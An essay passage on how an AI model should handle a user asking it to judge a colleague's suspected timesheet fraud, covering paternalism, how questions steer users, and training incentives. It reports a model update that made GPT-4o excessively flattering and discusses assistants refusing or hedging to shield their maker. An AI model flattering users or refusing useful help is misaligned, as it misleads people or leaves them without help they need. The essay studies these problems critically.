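The assistant gave her *a verdict with a script*. This had several merits. She had asked for it. If the man was cheating, a quick report would protect the hospital's money, and a firm answer can help someone who already knows what she ought to do and is putting it off. She could also challenge a stated verdict. But the assistant reached it without knowing about shift swaps or hearing from the man, and by writing the draft for her, it removed the last task that might have made her stop and think. If she had written "I believe he has claimed for hours he didn't work" herself, she might have noticed that she didn't yet know this.

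The assistant could instead have given her *considerations and a question back*. It might have told her that a mismatch can come from a swap or a clerical slip, that a large or repeated discrepancy is harder to explain innocently, and that the hospital may have a rule about who must be told. Then it could have asked whether anyone had checked for swaps and which way she was leaning. This reply brings out the fact most likely to change the answer, but it takes longer and would irritate someone who had already checked everything and not said so.

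The assistant could also have *refused to judge*, because it couldn't see the records and the hospital employs people who can. This is honest, and it protects the man from an opinion based on a few typed facts. It is more useful if the assistant also tells Teresa how to find the person who handles such discrepancies. If it says only that it can't comment on colleagues, she is no further along and may ask a less careful assistant.

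Offering the considerations and the question is the best default here, mainly because so much depends on a fact nobody has checked. The assistant can still firmly advise her to find out about swaps before accusing anyone, since that doesn't require it to judge the man. If she then finds no swap and asks what it thinks, it can give its opinion and reasons. If the hospital requires her to report every mismatch, the assistant should help her write a report that describes the mismatch without calling it fraud.

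### Whether holding back is paternalistic

One objection is that Teresa is an adult who asked for an answer. If the assistant has one and withholds it so that she can exercise her judgement, it has decided on her behalf what is good for her.

The philosopher Seana Shiffrin describes paternalism as substituting one's own judgement or agency for another person's. LSE's *Identity Threat* applies this to a case in which Tina takes over a decision about Ursula's education. Even if Ursula admits that Tina is better at choosing where to study, she can still resent what Tina did, because the choice mainly concerned Ursula and Tina didn't respect her as someone able to make it. An assistant that insists on teaching a person who only wants a train booked treats that person in much the same way.

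Cosmos Institute's *Brave New Nudge* argues that how deciding affects a person matters more than how good any particular decision is. It responds to Sunstein's proposal for "Choice Engines" that recommend options to people. If a woman accepts an engine's recommendation and gets a better car than she would have chosen alone, Sunstein counts this as a gain in welfare. *Brave New Nudge* objects that she never weighed the trade-offs or questioned her priorities, so she didn't exercise her judgement.

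That is too strong as a general rule. The buyer may have better uses for her judgement than cars, and whether to practise it on cars is surely up to her. The essay's concern applies more strongly when someone hands over nearly every decision, because they may lose the ability to tell which ones they would want to keep. Even then, the assistant can point this out and still give the answer.

The objection is weaker in the colleague's case. Paternalism means overriding someone for her own good, but the main reason for caution on Friday was possible harm to somebody else. Asking Teresa to check for swaps protects the colleague, and she has no special right to a quick verdict on him.

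Holding back can also deprive people of good advice, especially those who have nobody else to ask. A person with a solicitor loses little when an assistant tells her to consult one. The October 2025 Spec partly reflects this. The assistant was to give information on legal, medical and financial matters but leave definitive advice to licensed professionals. But when a user asked whether to buy a company's shares, OpenAI classed a reply that merely declined as a violation. The approved reply also declined to recommend the shares, but mentioned that broad index funds serve most people better and offered to set out the case for and against buying.

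Asking the user one useful question before giving an opinion only postpones the opinion. The question takes her little time or effort, and she can decline to answer it. But an assistant that responds to every request for its opinion with another question is in effect refusing to give one, while appearing to help.

### Whether questions and neutrality steer people too

An assistant that asks a question instead of giving a verdict still influences the user. "How would he feel if you accused him wrongly?" and "How much has the hospital lost?" are both reasonable questions, but the first discourages an accusation and the second encourages one. A question may even be harder to resist than an answer, because the user reaches the conclusion herself and so believes it is her own.

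Some questions steer less than others. The answer to "Has anyone checked for shift swaps?" could go either way, while a question about the man's feelings suggests a particular conclusion. The assistant can also tell her why it is asking. Developers could measure the remaining influence by randomly assigning users different opening questions, as Krügel and colleagues did with opposite advice. If users' decisions differ depending on the question, the question partly acts as a recommendation.

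An assistant can set out both sides in a neutral tone and still favour one through its choice of arguments, their order or the length it gives each. Neutrality also requires someone to decide which questions are open. The October 2025 Spec told the assistant to answer plainly when a question had no moral ambiguity, but people disagree about which questions those are.

That version let a developer, meaning a business that builds a product on OpenAI's models, instruct the assistant to answer as an opponent of affirmative action. OpenAI noted that users might not know the developer had changed the default. The company generally allowed this, but its usage policies prohibited some forms of deliberate deception, and it placed tighter limits on outside customisation of ChatGPT.

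An assistant that leans towards one answer should often say so, because Teresa can argue with an opinion she can see. But openness doesn't make an opinion less influential. In the experiment by Velez and colleagues, open argument moved people far more than hidden persuasion did. It can help if Teresa gives her own view first, because she can then weigh the assistant's opinion against it and notice if she changes her mind.

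### What approval rewards

A company can write a rule that its assistant should ask Teresa a question, and then train the assistant to do something else. The people whose preferences guide training choose between replies before anyone has acted on the advice, when a firm verdict with a finished draft looks more helpful than a question about shift swaps. If most of them choose the verdict, training rewards the assistant for taking over, even if nobody at the company intended it.

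In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it had made the model excessively flattering. The company later explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down, which it believed had helped weaken the signal that kept flattery in check. Flattering someone is different from deciding for her, but rewarding immediate approval can encourage both. Sharma and colleagues found that users approved of conversations with disempowerment potential more often than average, but that selecting replies with a preference model did not make disempowering ones much more common.

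Commercial incentives can push the same way. Gutoreva and colleagues describe a conflict between comfort and growth, in which AI systems optimise for reduced effort while people need some effort to develop. An assistant that asks more questions may lose users to one that asks fewer, and an employer who pays for faster work may see each question as a delay. In a March 2026 explanation of its approach, OpenAI commits to optimising for benefit to users, not for revenue or for time on its products that doesn't benefit them. Outsiders would need to know what the company rewards in training to tell whether it keeps that commitment.

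Companies also have a reason to make their assistants hold back too much, because a refusal or disclaimer can protect the company from blame for bad advice even when it doesn't help the user. An assistant's restraint therefore doesn't prove that its maker cares about people's autonomy.

Developers could reduce the conflict by asking for approval later. A week after Friday, they could ask Teresa whether she would want the assistant to handle such a question the same way again. They would then rely less on guessing what she would think on reflection. Few people would reply, and the outcome would influence those who did. Teresa might praise a reckless verdict because the man turned out to be guilty. The developers would learn more if they also asked some users the same evening, before those users knew the outcome, and if they randomly gave users either a verdict or a question and compared the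 two groups.
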